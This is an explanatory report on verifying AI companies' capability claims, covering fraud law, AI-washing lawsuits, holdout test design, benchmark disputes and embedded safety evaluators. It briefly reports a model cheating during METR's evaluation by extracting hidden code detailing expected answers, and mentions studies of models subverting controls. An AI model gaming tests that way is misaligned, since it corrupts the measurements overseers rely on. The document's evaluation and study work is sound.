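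European advertising law resembles the FTC's approach. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, authorities can act against misleading advertising without proving intent or negligence. They can demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader doesn't provide it. A separate directive has similar rules for advertisements aimed at businesses, as Tallow's are. In the UK, the advertising industry's code requires companies to hold documentary evidence before they publish an objective claim. The Advertising Standards Authority, which applies the code, can't impose fines. Since April 2025, however, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers.

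### Whose knowledge counts

In a company, one person may know the true figure while another publishes the false one. This can affect whether the company is liable. Investors accused the oil company Exxon and three former officers of misleading them about the value of its reserves. The judge told the jury that a company has scienter "only when that state of mind is possessed by a single corporate official", and that jurors could not combine what different employees knew. In 2026, after a 14-day trial, the jury rejected every claim, according to Goodwin's *Securities Snapshot* (2026).

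Suppose one of Tallow's engineers knows that it reads 70% of invoices, and a marketing manager who has never met him writes "96%" in a report to investors. Under this instruction, combining the engineer's knowledge with the manager's statement does not establish fraud. But the instruction also covers officials who ordered, approved or supplied information for a statement. If the head of engineering knew the 70% figure and sent the manager the 96% figure, the company can have scienter through him.

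Other courts are more flexible. In a 2008 securities case, a federal appeals court in Chicago imagined General Motors announcing sales of a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. Officials who knew the business would have had to approve such an announcement, so a court could infer that the company knew it was false without identifying which official knew. An AI company would come close to this example if it advertised 96% automation when people did all the work, but not if it advertised 96% accuracy when the true figure was 91%.

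### Puffery, opinions and forecasts

Some sentences are hard to prosecute whatever the speaker knew, because they don't assert a fact that anyone can check. Tallow's maker might write:

- "Tallow is the future of bookkeeping." This is puffery, praise so vague that no reasonable buyer or investor would rely on it.
- "We believe Tallow is more accurate than any rival." This is an opinion. It can still mislead if the speaker doesn't believe it, if it contains a false fact, or if it leaves out something important about its basis, such as that nobody has tested a rival.
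- "By next June, Tallow will read handwritten invoices." This is a forward-looking statement, which can't be true or false when the company makes it.

When investors sue a public company over a forecast, US law generally protects the company if it attached meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investors can't prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. Proving that the speaker was reckless isn't enough. The protection doesn't bind the SEC or prosecutors, and it doesn't cover private start-ups or statements about the present. A statement such as "Tallow already reads handwriting in our laboratory" is about the present, so it isn't protected even if it appears next to a forecast.

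All three kinds of statement appear in an August 2026 ruling on TELUS International, a company that sells customer service and AI data services. Investors alleged that its main generative AI product was little more than another company's chatbot behind a TELUS interface. A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Grants Motion To Dismiss Securities Class Action* (2026) explains why Judge Victor Marrero dismissed the suit. He treated "premium provider" as puffery and the claim that TELUS was "better positioned than most" to benefit from AI as an opinion. Several of the disputed forecasts were warnings about risk, and he declined to treat those warnings as fraud.

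More specific claims have survived. Christie and Manningham (2026), in *The Rising Tide of AI-Washing Cases in Securities Fraud Litigation*, describe a case against Upstart, which uses AI to assess borrowers. Upstart had advertised a "significant advantage" over traditional credit scores and an ability to respond "very dynamically" to economic changes. The court allowed the claims partly because the investors alleged that the model lacked these verifiable advantages. An outsider could check both against loan defaults. (Christie and Manningham's firm represents investors, and a ruling at this stage doesn't decide whether the allegations are true.)

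### Apple's delayed Siri features

In June 2024, Apple announced AI upgrades to its voice assistant, Siri. It delayed some of them in March 2025, and two months later chief executive Tim Cook said that a "more personal" Siri was "taking a bit longer than we thought". Investors led by South Korea's National Pension Service sued. *Apple, Inc*, a summary of their complaint by the law firm Kessler Topaz, alleges that Apple promised the upgrades for the fall of 2024 when it barely had a working prototype, and announced them with video mock-ups of technology that did not exist. Apple responds that there is no proof it knew in June 2024 that two of the features would take longer than expected, according to Reuters' *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction*.

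The engineers' own schedule would be much better evidence in this dispute than the delay or an unfinished prototype in June. Neither of those is enough to settle it, because honest software teams often miss deadlines and a company can reasonably expect to finish a feature later. A schedule showing completion by September would have given the promise a basis. But if an executive read a schedule showing completion in 2026 and still promised the features for the fall, the executive probably knew the promise was false.

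A company can learn more while an advertisement is running, so an investigator has to compare each advertisement with the latest schedule that the people who approved it had seen, as well as with what Apple knew at the conference.

Customers brought a separate suit over the same features, which Apple agreed to settle for $250 million without admitting wrongdoing (Washington Examiner's *Apple reaches $250 million settlement with customers over AI capabilities* (2026)). In July 2026, a federal judge gave the settlement preliminary approval and scheduled the final hearing for September 29, 2027. The order does not decide the merits of the case, and it lists a presumptive payment of $25 per device (US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026)).

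The Next Web counted roughly 36 million eligible owners, so the sum comes to about $7 per owner. A company might pay that to avoid a trial even if it had deceived no one, so the sum doesn't amount to an admission.

### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks six kinds of evidence by how hard each is to explain if the company believed its claim. The ranking applies to evidence that concerns the advertised capability and dates from before the claim.

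| Evidence, strongest first | Innocent reading | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified records | An employee forged them and deceived the speaker too | Auditors or investors who check with the supposed source; prosecutors |
| Internal tests that contradict the claim | They covered another version, were too small, or never reached the speaker | Whistleblowers; regulators; litigants |
| One story for investors, another for engineers | The figures measure different things | Journalists or litigants who can compare the pitch with internal messages |
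| Instructions to conceal | The company was protecting trade secrets or customers' privacy | Whistleblowers; journalists with inside sources; regulators |
| Ignored warnings | Managers looked into them and reasonably disagreed | Whistleblowers; litigants; regulators |
| Motive alone | Honest companies need money too | Anyone who reads financial reports |

A falsified record is the strongest evidence only if it supports the claim in question. An altered test log can show that somebody lied about the product's accuracy, while a forged bank statement shows a lie about money and doesn't establish whether the product works.

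An internal test result can directly prove that a company knew its claim was false, but a company that tests often will get some bad results by chance. If Tallow really reads 96% of invoices correctly, it will get 45 or fewer right in about 5% of 50-invoice tests. If staff run 20 such tests, there is about a 63% chance of at least one score that low. A lawyer searching the company's files will find that test and put it in the complaint, which is selective reporting by the other side. The investigator should ask for the complete test log, then check which results the person who made the claim had seen. Chance couldn't explain a score of 700 out of 1,000 on the current version, however.

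When an executive gives investors one figure and engineers another, the message to the engineers shows what the executive believed, provided both figures measure the same thing at the same time. Presto's "non-intervention" rate and its rate of human help could both be accurate, because they measured involvement by different people. The strongest evidence of this kind is two messages about the same measure, sent by one person a few days apart.

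To use concealment as evidence, an investigator has to infer what the person was hiding and why. "Don't tell customers which model we use" protects an ordinary commercial secret, whereas "Delete the failed runs before the investors visit" shows that the speaker wanted to hide failures from investors. When the orders are less explicit, an investigator can look at who was allowed to see the results. A company protecting a trade secret would normally show investors its results under a confidentiality agreement, even if it kept the method secret.

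An engineer's warning is weaker evidence because people in any large project disagree, and the pessimists are sometimes wrong. The manager's response is more informative. If the manager ordered a new test and it supported the claim, the warning helps the defense. Telling the engineer to stop putting such concerns in writing is stronger evidence that the company knew than merely ignoring the warning.

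Motive by itself is almost no evidence that a company knew its claim was false. Suppose 95% of fraudulent companies and 90% of honest ones are trying to raise money when they make a false claim. Learning that a company was raising money would then increase the probability of fraud from 10% to only about 10.5%, a likelihood ratio of 1.06. The investors in the Exxon case lost after arguing that the company wanted to protect its credit rating and complete a debt offering.

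### Getting the evidence

Most of this evidence is inside the company, but investors who sue normally can't demand internal documents until the judge has decided that their complaint is good enough. The complaint must give specific facts that support a strong inference of scienter, one that a reasonable person would find at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. To get those facts without the documents, investors need knowledgeable witnesses.

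The investors suing TELUS had four confidential witnesses, but three of them spoke only about one division the company had acquired. The complaint identified no specific information the executives had at the time that contradicted their statements. Later admissions that some cost-cutting was taking longer than expected did not show what anyone had known earlier. The investors also argued that executives must know about their company's core operations. Marrero held that this argument can't establish scienter by itself, and the complaint offered no other basis for finding it.

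A suit against the data company Innodata failed in April 2026 for similar reasons. Investors alleged that Innodata had no viable AI technology and that its AI platform was rudimentary software built by a handful of employees, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. But Bloomberg Law's *Innodata Defeats Investor Suit Over ‘Rudimentary’ AI Offerings* (2026) reports that former employees acting as witnesses conceded that the company had at least one working AI product, which undercut the first allegation. The judge also found too little detail to infer that the witnesses knew what they claimed to know (MLex's *Innodata gets investor's amended US claims dismissed* (2026)). A different working product would have been weaker evidence against a narrower allegation, such as that one named product did not do what a particular advertisement promised.

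Better witnesses can make a weak complaint strong enough to proceed. Investors in ChargePoint, which makes chargers for electric cars, accused it of inflating its revenue. The judge rejected their earlier complaints but allowed the third amended version to proceed in May 2026. Goodwin notes that this version drew on nine former employees, a witness at a major reseller and a whistleblower suit by the company's former lawyer. The complaint matched each disputed statement with facts from the same period. In another case, a court ordered a law firm to pay about $287,000 after it filed a complaint that gave no specific facts to show that executives of an airline holding company knew their accounts were wrong.

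Whistleblowers can reveal evidence sooner, and the SEC pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in larger cases. But they may hold a grudge or have seen only part of the company. They may also be repeating what colleagues told them, as LeCun may have been when he said Meta had "fudged" results for Llama 4. Investigators can check their accounts against dated documents. Journalists can protect these sources and publish quickly, but they can't force anyone to answer.

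Litigants and regulators can obtain evidence of what a company knew. Lawyers can question employees under oath, and the answers may matter beyond that dispute. The testimony about how Tesla made its 2016 video, for example, came from a lawsuit over a fatal crash. The SEC and FTC can demand documents before they bring a case, but they first need a reason to look. Nisli points out that the SEC does not routinely review the material that private start-ups show investors, so a fraud may stay hidden until an investor or whistleblower comes forward. If the company goes bankrupt, a court-appointed trustee may take over its files, including some its former managers would rather have kept confidential.

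### Lies about money at AI companies

Fraud at an AI company can involve claims about things other than what its AI can do. In June 2024, the SEC and federal prosecutors separately charged Ilit Raz, the founder of Joonko, which sold software for recruiting job candidates, over overlapping but not identical claims. According to Rhinesmith, Marcus and colleagues, in *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors*, the SEC alleges that Raz lied about Joonko's customers, revenue and technology. The SEC disputes her claims that the company offered "automated" recruiting with "seven different AI algorithms", and alleges that she fabricated customer testimonials.

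The indictment focuses on revenue and customers, citing a forged bank statement and fictitious purchase orders. It doesn't identify any specific false statement about the AI. Prosecutors could win without proving anything about the seven algorithms, so a conviction alone wouldn't show that Joonko's technology claims were false. A bankruptcy court later approved a $500,000 payment from Joonko to Raz, but CTech's *Joonko to pay $500,000 to ex-CEO Ilit Raz* reports that this didn't resolve the fraud proceedings.

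The charges against Joanna Smith-Griffin are further from capability fraud. She founded AllHere, which built a chatbot for schools in Los Angeles. In November 2024, prosecutors accused her of inflating the company's finances to obtain millions of dollars from investors (US Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024)). She allegedly also lied about its contracts with school districts. Gizmodo's *Another Forbes 30 Under 30 CEO Is Indicted for Fraud* describes how one investor became suspicious. During a video call with AllHere's outside financial consultant, the investor received an e-mail in the consultant's name about contracts that did not exist. The investor exposed the forgery without needing to know anything about chatbots, by asking the consultant, who denied sending the e-mail. Prosecutors allege that Smith-Griffin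 had created the address.

iLearningEngines, which sold AI training software, reported about $421 million in revenue for 2023. An indictment unsealed in April 2026 alleges that at least 90% of its reported revenue was fake. Its former chief executive and finance chief allegedly signed sham contracts with companies controlled by employees, friends and relatives, then sent investors' and lenders' money to these "customers" and back again. Prosecutors publicized the case as one about excitement over AI, but Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) observes that the charged conduct did not itself concern AI. Investors may take 1,000 paying customers as a sign that a product works, so fake customers can mislead them about its quality too. They still don't show that the product fails.

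Some weaker cases against AI companies also concern things other than what their AI can do. The part of an investor suit against the voice-recognition company SoundHound AI that survived in May 2026 concerns statements about fixing its internal controls (A&O Shearman's *Northern District Of California Grants In Part And Denies In Part Motion* (2026)). The FTC's March 2026 settlement with Air AI, which sold an AI customer service app, covers promises about earnings and refunds, as Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. Counting AI fraud cases by the defendants' industry rather than by the charges will therefore overstate how often companies lie about what AI can do.

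### Allegations, settlements and findings

Shikowitz, McCall and Massa (2026), in *AI-Related Securities Suits Coalesce Around Recurring Themes*, cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions filed in 2025, up from seven in 2023. They add that such suits settle more often than others and judges dismiss them less often. These figures can't show how many companies lied, because a settlement usually leaves the facts undecided, and a judge who dismisses a complaint decides only that the allegations, even if true, are not enough. An indictment means a grand jury found enough evidence to bring charges.

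| Case | Latest reported step | Status of the accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Workado | Final FTC order, August 2025 | Settled |
| DoNotPay | Final FTC order, early 2025 | Settled |
| Joonko | SEC complaint and indictment, June 2024; later reported unresolved | Alleged |
| AllHere | Indictment, November 2024 | Alleged |
| iLearningEngines | Indictment unsealed, April 2026 | Alleged |
| Siri, customers' suit | Preliminary approval, July 2026 | Settlement awaiting final approval |
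| Siri, investors' suit | Motion to dismiss awaiting a decision, May 2026 | Alleged |
| Innodata | Dismissed in April 2026, with permission to file again | Inadequately pleaded |
| TELUS International | Dismissed, August 2026 | Inadequately pleaded |

None of these cases has produced a court finding that a company knowingly lied about what its AI could do. But Ramil Palafox, the founder of PGI Global, was convicted after selling memberships in what he called an AI-powered trading platform. Nisli reports that the platform did not exist, that Palafox raised about $198 million and paid earlier investors with newer investors' money, and that a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in February 2026. He could hardly have believed in a platform that nobody had built, so his case required no fine judgment about benchmarks or accuracy.

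## Access and holdout tests for outside investigators

The AlphaChip dispute has lasted for years partly because the two sides never agreed in advance on a fair test. If a company and its critics settle the terms before either knows the result, the loser has much less to argue about. The most convincing kind of test is usually a holdout, in which the developer can't see the questions until it has finalized the model.

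### A holdout test, step by step

Suppose an association of accountants wants to check Tallow's 96%. It first agrees with Tallow's maker on a written claim that the version on the standard subscription copies all ten fields correctly from at least 96% of typed, cleanly scanned English invoices, without human help. A rejected invoice counts as a failure. They also agree on what would refute the claim, say fewer than 950 correct invoices out of 1,000. A product with a true accuracy of 96% would fail this test less than 5% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 93% would fail about 99% of the time. Because the conditions are in writing, the maker can't blame a failure on creased paper.

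The maker then names one version and stops changing it. If customers install the software themselves, the association records a hash of the files. If Tallow runs on the maker's servers, the testers subscribe under a name the maker won't recognize. Entering a single version prevents the maker from testing twelve versions and reporting only the best, though the maker could still quietly change what runs on its servers.

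The testers draw the tasks only now, choosing at random from invoices that arrived at member firms after the maker fixed the version. Two clerks record the correct answers independently, and a third settles disagreements. The new invoices can't have been in the training data, so nobody has to rely on contamination detectors, which are often wrong. Unlike GSM1k, which had to match GSM8K in difficulty, the sample doesn't have to match the maker's old test, because the claim is about customers' invoices and the testers are sampling those directly. The testers publish a hash of the test file before the first run so they can prove later that they didn't swap any questions. They can use the invoices only once, since the maker's servers will have copies after that run.

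Before the run, both sides agree on the number of attempts (one per invoice, because that is what subscribers get) and try the grader on invoices outside the test. If they leave the grading rule open, the company can later pick the rule that gives the best figure, which can make the result almost meaningless. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR normally counts them as failures, but it considered none of the three estimates robust.

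During the test, the association logs every input, output, crash and repeat, and gives a copy to a third party. This makes it hard for either side to invent results or drop inconvenient ones.

Finally, the association publishes the result, whatever it is, on a date it announced before the test. Without this step, the maker can still report results selectively. Suppose Tallow really reads 90% of invoices and its maker commissions ten confidential tests of 50 invoices each. The chance that at least one test scores 96% or more is about 69%, and the maker can publish only that one as an independent result.

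Hidden human work is the hardest explanation to rule out. Submitting all 1,000 invoices at once would expose a small team of clerks, but only running Tallow on a disconnected computer, with an observer in the room, would rule out human work entirely. Passing the test also wouldn't show how well Tallow handles phone photographs, which the written claim doesn't cover.

If Tallow scores 70%, the association can use the same material to find out why its maker measured 96%. Scoring the new answers with the maker's old grader shows how much a lenient grader contributed. Rerunning the old invoices shows whether Tallow does better on those, and allowing three readings per invoice shows how much the extra attempts helped. The association still won't know what anyone at the company believed. Finding that out usually takes internal records or testimony under oath.

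### FrontierMath

In November 2024, the research organization Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing leading models, without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch asked before the launch, but OpenAI agreed only ahead of the announcement of o3, an OpenAI model that later set a record on the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known about the arrangement.

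Even when Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the FrontierMath benchmark, it did not explain who owned the problems or could see them. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It had the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that Epoch was still finalizing. In a discussion of the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the material, and a commenter urged Epoch to get the agreement in writing. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, who believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch "can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model".

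None of this is much evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, since it would have had the files whether or not it did. But readers could no longer rule it out. Other researchers could not easily check the problems for errors either, because Epoch cannot share them without OpenAI's written permission.

OpenAI was to receive the problems in the holdout set but not the solutions. That prevents a developer from accidentally training a model on Epoch's solutions. A determined developer could still hire mathematicians to solve the 50 problems and train a model on their work, but this would be expensive, hard to pass off as innocent and likely to leave records.

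Fifty problems are also too few to detect moderate inflation reliably. Suppose a model would score 40% on problems it hasn't seen, but gets 50% on 250 exposed problems because it has seen some of the solutions. The gap between its scores on the exposed and held-out problems has a standard error of about 7.6 points, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the 10-point inflation only about 37% of the time. A holdout set of this size is better for catching a model that has memorized most of the benchmark. Epoch's later benchmark of open Erdős problems mostly avoids the difficulty, because there should be no solutions to leak.

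### Why Epoch's scores differ from developers' scores

Epoch AI also runs existing benchmarks and publishes its settings, so outsiders can see what produced each score. Epoch's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the prompt, the software tools each model gets and the limit on how much text it can process. Epoch blocks network access and deletes the part of each repository's history that contains the human fix. It uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on its computers.

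Leaving out 16 tasks can change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, and Epoch calculates a change of only 0.1 for one model. The scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and passes the results back, can matter far more. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 solved 33% of the tasks with Epoch's tools, while DeepSeek had reported 57.6% with a scaffold called Agentless. In Epoch's runs, some models often failed because they couldn't call the tools correctly. Developers also tune models for some scaffolds more than others.

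The gap of nearly 25 points between DeepSeek's figure of about 57% and the other score of about 33% could easily look like fraud. To check, an investigator would run R1-0528 with the Agentless scaffold at DeepSeek's settings. If it scored about 57%, DeepSeek's figure would be accurate for that scaffold, though a customer using different tools could still be disappointed. If it stayed near 33%, DeepSeek would need to explain the discrepancy.

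Epoch upgraded its own scaffold, test environment and token limits in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. It gave the new setup a new version number and retested key models, because comparing an old score with a new one would have credited models with gains that came from the testing software.

Any faults in the benchmark also affect an independent rerun. Brand and Denain estimated in June 2025 that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. OpenAI's later audit found a larger share, and Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

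### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders rarely get access to internal records, but in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like" access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun doing so with a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people who work in Anthropic's offices and can use its internal tools much as its own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within those categories.

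These categories may be narrow, but they covered much of the evidence in the team's first assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning behind the conclusions.

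METR also compared a public claim with the company's private figures. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version of the report and said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording could have been true, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the estimate was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

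OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

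Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, don't let OpenAI redact a finding simply because it is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The limit on publishing what employees say would seriously hinder a fraud investigation, where an engineer's account of a meeting may be the only evidence of what a manager knew.

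Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception. Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff, decides on requests for more access, and bars Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will publish a list of the requests OpenAI declined, and it acknowledges that its access is not "employee-like".

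NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that critics said this fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

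The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now evaluate general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act without an invitation from their providers, restrict the models' sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including source code. It can do this to check a provider's compliance when the documents it has obtained are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models.

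### Safety claims and sales claims

The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are about safety, and none of them commits an assessor to check an advertised benchmark score, a launch video or a promise to customers. The assessors may still uncover something relevant, as METR did with the factor of 2. But a company may be tempted to understate what its models can do when it makes a safety claim, while its sales staff are tempted to overstate it. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities has little reason to investigate a model that turns out weaker than advertised.

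The Commission's power may extend a little further. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give the companies that build on them information about the models' capabilities and limitations, so a false score in that information could raise a question of compliance. A false advertisement for Tallow would fall under consumer and advertising law instead, because the Commission's power covers general-purpose models and not the invoice readers that companies build from them.

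Methods for evaluating AI safety claims would transfer well to sales claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) objects that companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control. Sales claims are often easier to check. For example, an investigator could test the claim "Tallow reads 96% of typed invoices" with a few definitions and a sample of invoices.

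### Dependent auditors and unexamined start-ups

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees.

Money and contracts can also make assessors dependent on the company they assess. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviews and approves its outside assessors' publications and offers all of them payment, never contingent on the result. An assessor hoping for the next contract may still soften a finding. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR reported that OpenAI's review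 had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence of independence, because an evaluator under the company's control would have been less likely to publish it. But the disagreement was mild, and METR endorsed the company's main conclusion about risk. Publishing a finding that threatened a product launch would be stronger evidence. Until then, readers have reason to discount a favorable report when the company controls access and the evidence is secret. They have much less reason to discount a holdout test of a product anyone can buy, since they can repeat the test without the company's permission.

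Outside funding would also help. The essay *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes independent organizations that run tests for many developers. It cites Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings since 1997 and which carmakers join voluntarily. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

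None of these arrangements covers small companies. Nate, Joonko and Workado were all far smaller than the developers that now host assessors, and nobody embeds a team in a start-up that sells invoice-reading software. Customers of such companies have to arrange their own tests. If two clerks each take three minutes to record the answers for an invoice, preparing the association's 1,000 invoices takes 100 hours in total. An association can spare that time, but a shop with four employees can't. The shop can still try the product on 50 of its own invoices before it subscribes. A product that reads 70% of invoices correctly would typically get 35 right, and one that reads 96% would get 48, so 50 invoices are enough to tell them apart.

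Neither test would have protected Nate's investors, who needed to know whether people were doing the work. But an investor has more bargaining power than a shop and can refuse to invest until the company shares its payroll records and complete test logs.
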